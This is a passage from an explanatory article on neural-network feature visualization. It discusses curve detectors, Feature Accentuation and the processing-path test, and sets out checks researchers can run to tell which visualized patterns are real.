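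Drawn curves gave a more direct test because the team could change one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The unit responded most strongly to curves with the direction and curvature shown in its visualization. It responded to a wide range of curve sizes, and colour made little difference. Angles activated it less than curves did, and rounding off an angle increased the activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes similar tests with synthetic images for units that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine detail.

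The network's weights provide evidence that does not depend on the choice of images. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how earlier line and edge detectors combine into curve detectors. They then built a small network by hand using the same ideas, and its units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and directions roughly as the trained units did.

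The results of all these methods agree about the curve, but the visualizations also show unexplained short lines at right angles to it, which the team calls "combing". These lines might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings in the training photographs, or they might be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors. Tests with the drawings also showed that tiny changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the visualization does not show this sensitivity.

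Visualizations were harder to interpret one layer later. Unit 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans viewed at an angle.

This success does not contradict the processing-path test by Geirhos and colleagues. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the input and respond to a shape that is easy to draw, while the test used visualizations of classes at the end of the network. Many more images can score highly for a class than for a curve detector without resembling a photograph.

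### Starting from a photograph

Starting the optimization from a photograph might keep the activations closer to natural ones. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, combine this with a penalty on how far the image's activations in an early layer move from those of the original photograph:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0))\big\|\Big]$$

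Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $h$ gives the activations in the early layer, and $a$ is the activation of the unit. The program stores $x$ as scaled Fourier coefficients and applies the same random transformation $\tau$ to $x$ and $x_0$. The result is a version of the photograph that exaggerates the features that activate the unit.

Hamblin and colleagues edited 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, raising each photograph's score for its correct class. They then ran a version of the processing-path test on Inception-V1. They compared each edited image with other photographs of its class but not with its own original, which would have matched it too easily.

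The edited images passed, as their internal activations correlated with those of natural photographs even more strongly than the photographs' activations correlated with one another. Ordinary visualizations did poorly again. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the edited images scored closer to ordinary visualizations, so starting from a photograph was not enough on its own.

The method guarantees part of this success. With a large enough $\lambda$, the photograph stays unchanged and so passes the test automatically. The penalty also directly rewards natural activations in one of the layers that the test measures.

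An edited image can score higher than real photographs by exaggerating what is typical of its class, which does not make it more natural than a photograph. For example, suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an unrelated individual part of equal variance. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, but the shared part alone correlates with each photograph at 0.71.

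The edited images can also suggest features that were never in the photograph. When the team edited a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, the image changed dramatically, although almost nothing in the original supported that class. They recommend showing the changes only in regions that already activate the unit strongly compared with regions of other photographs.

In a deliberately difficult prediction task, people were right 58% of the time with edited images, 56% with a strongly activating photograph and 50% with neither. Passing the path test therefore improved people's predictions at most slightly in this task.

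The parametrization still affected what the edits looked like. In one example where every method started from the same photograph, optimizing pixels added adversarial noise, while optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients produced meaningful changes. MACO, with its amplitudes fixed to those of the photograph, gave slightly noisier images with less contrast. Hamblin and colleagues ran the path test only with Fourier coefficients, so the test does not show how much the parametrization contributed to the result.

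### Checks that researchers can run

Repeating a visualization from different random starts can show which details depend on the starting image. Bladon and Bent used five starts for each brain region and report that all five images for the face area contained eyes, noses or mouths, in different arrangements. In their published figure, however, they replaced one of those images with the clearest face their method had produced, so the figure overstates how reliably a clear face appears. Comparing different starts also cannot reveal an effect that the parametrization has on every run.

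Changing the parametrization can help show which parts of an image reflect how the network treats natural images. When Bladon and Bent switched from grey to colour, the face-like structure remained and the predicted activity was almost the same (0.343 against 0.339), but a pink and teal tint and fine texture appeared. The shared structure is more likely than the tint to affect the model's response. A detail that appears under only one parametrization could still be real, because the others may be unable to show it, just as MACO cannot show the grating.

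Visualizing a network with random weights can show which patterns do not depend on training. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) visualized units in five trained vision transformers and in one with random weights, to check that the patterns came from learned features. If the untrained network produces the same grid or clouds, the likely sources are the architecture, the optimizer and the parametrization. When a generator produces the images, the same control can reveal scenery that appears regardless of what the network has learned.

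The control works best when all settings match. Ramtoula and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.0 for two of the trained models and 0.1 for the others, so some of the differences between the models' images may come from the learning rate. A pattern that is absent from the random network can also be useless for understanding photographs. Adversarial static depends heavily on the learned weights, as the comparison with robust networks showed, so it could easily pass this check.

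Dataset examples can show whether the pattern matters in practice if they include weak activations as well as strong ones. Photographs that contain the pattern but don't activate the unit are especially useful because they reveal conditions that the visualization doesn't show.

Controlled stimuli can separate a feature from its usual surroundings, such as a curve from a clock. They can also show how quickly a unit's response fades as the pattern changes, which a single optimized image cannot. But they test only the properties that someone thought to vary. Visualizations can suggest which properties to test, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them this way, to explore what a unit might detect rather than to confirm it.
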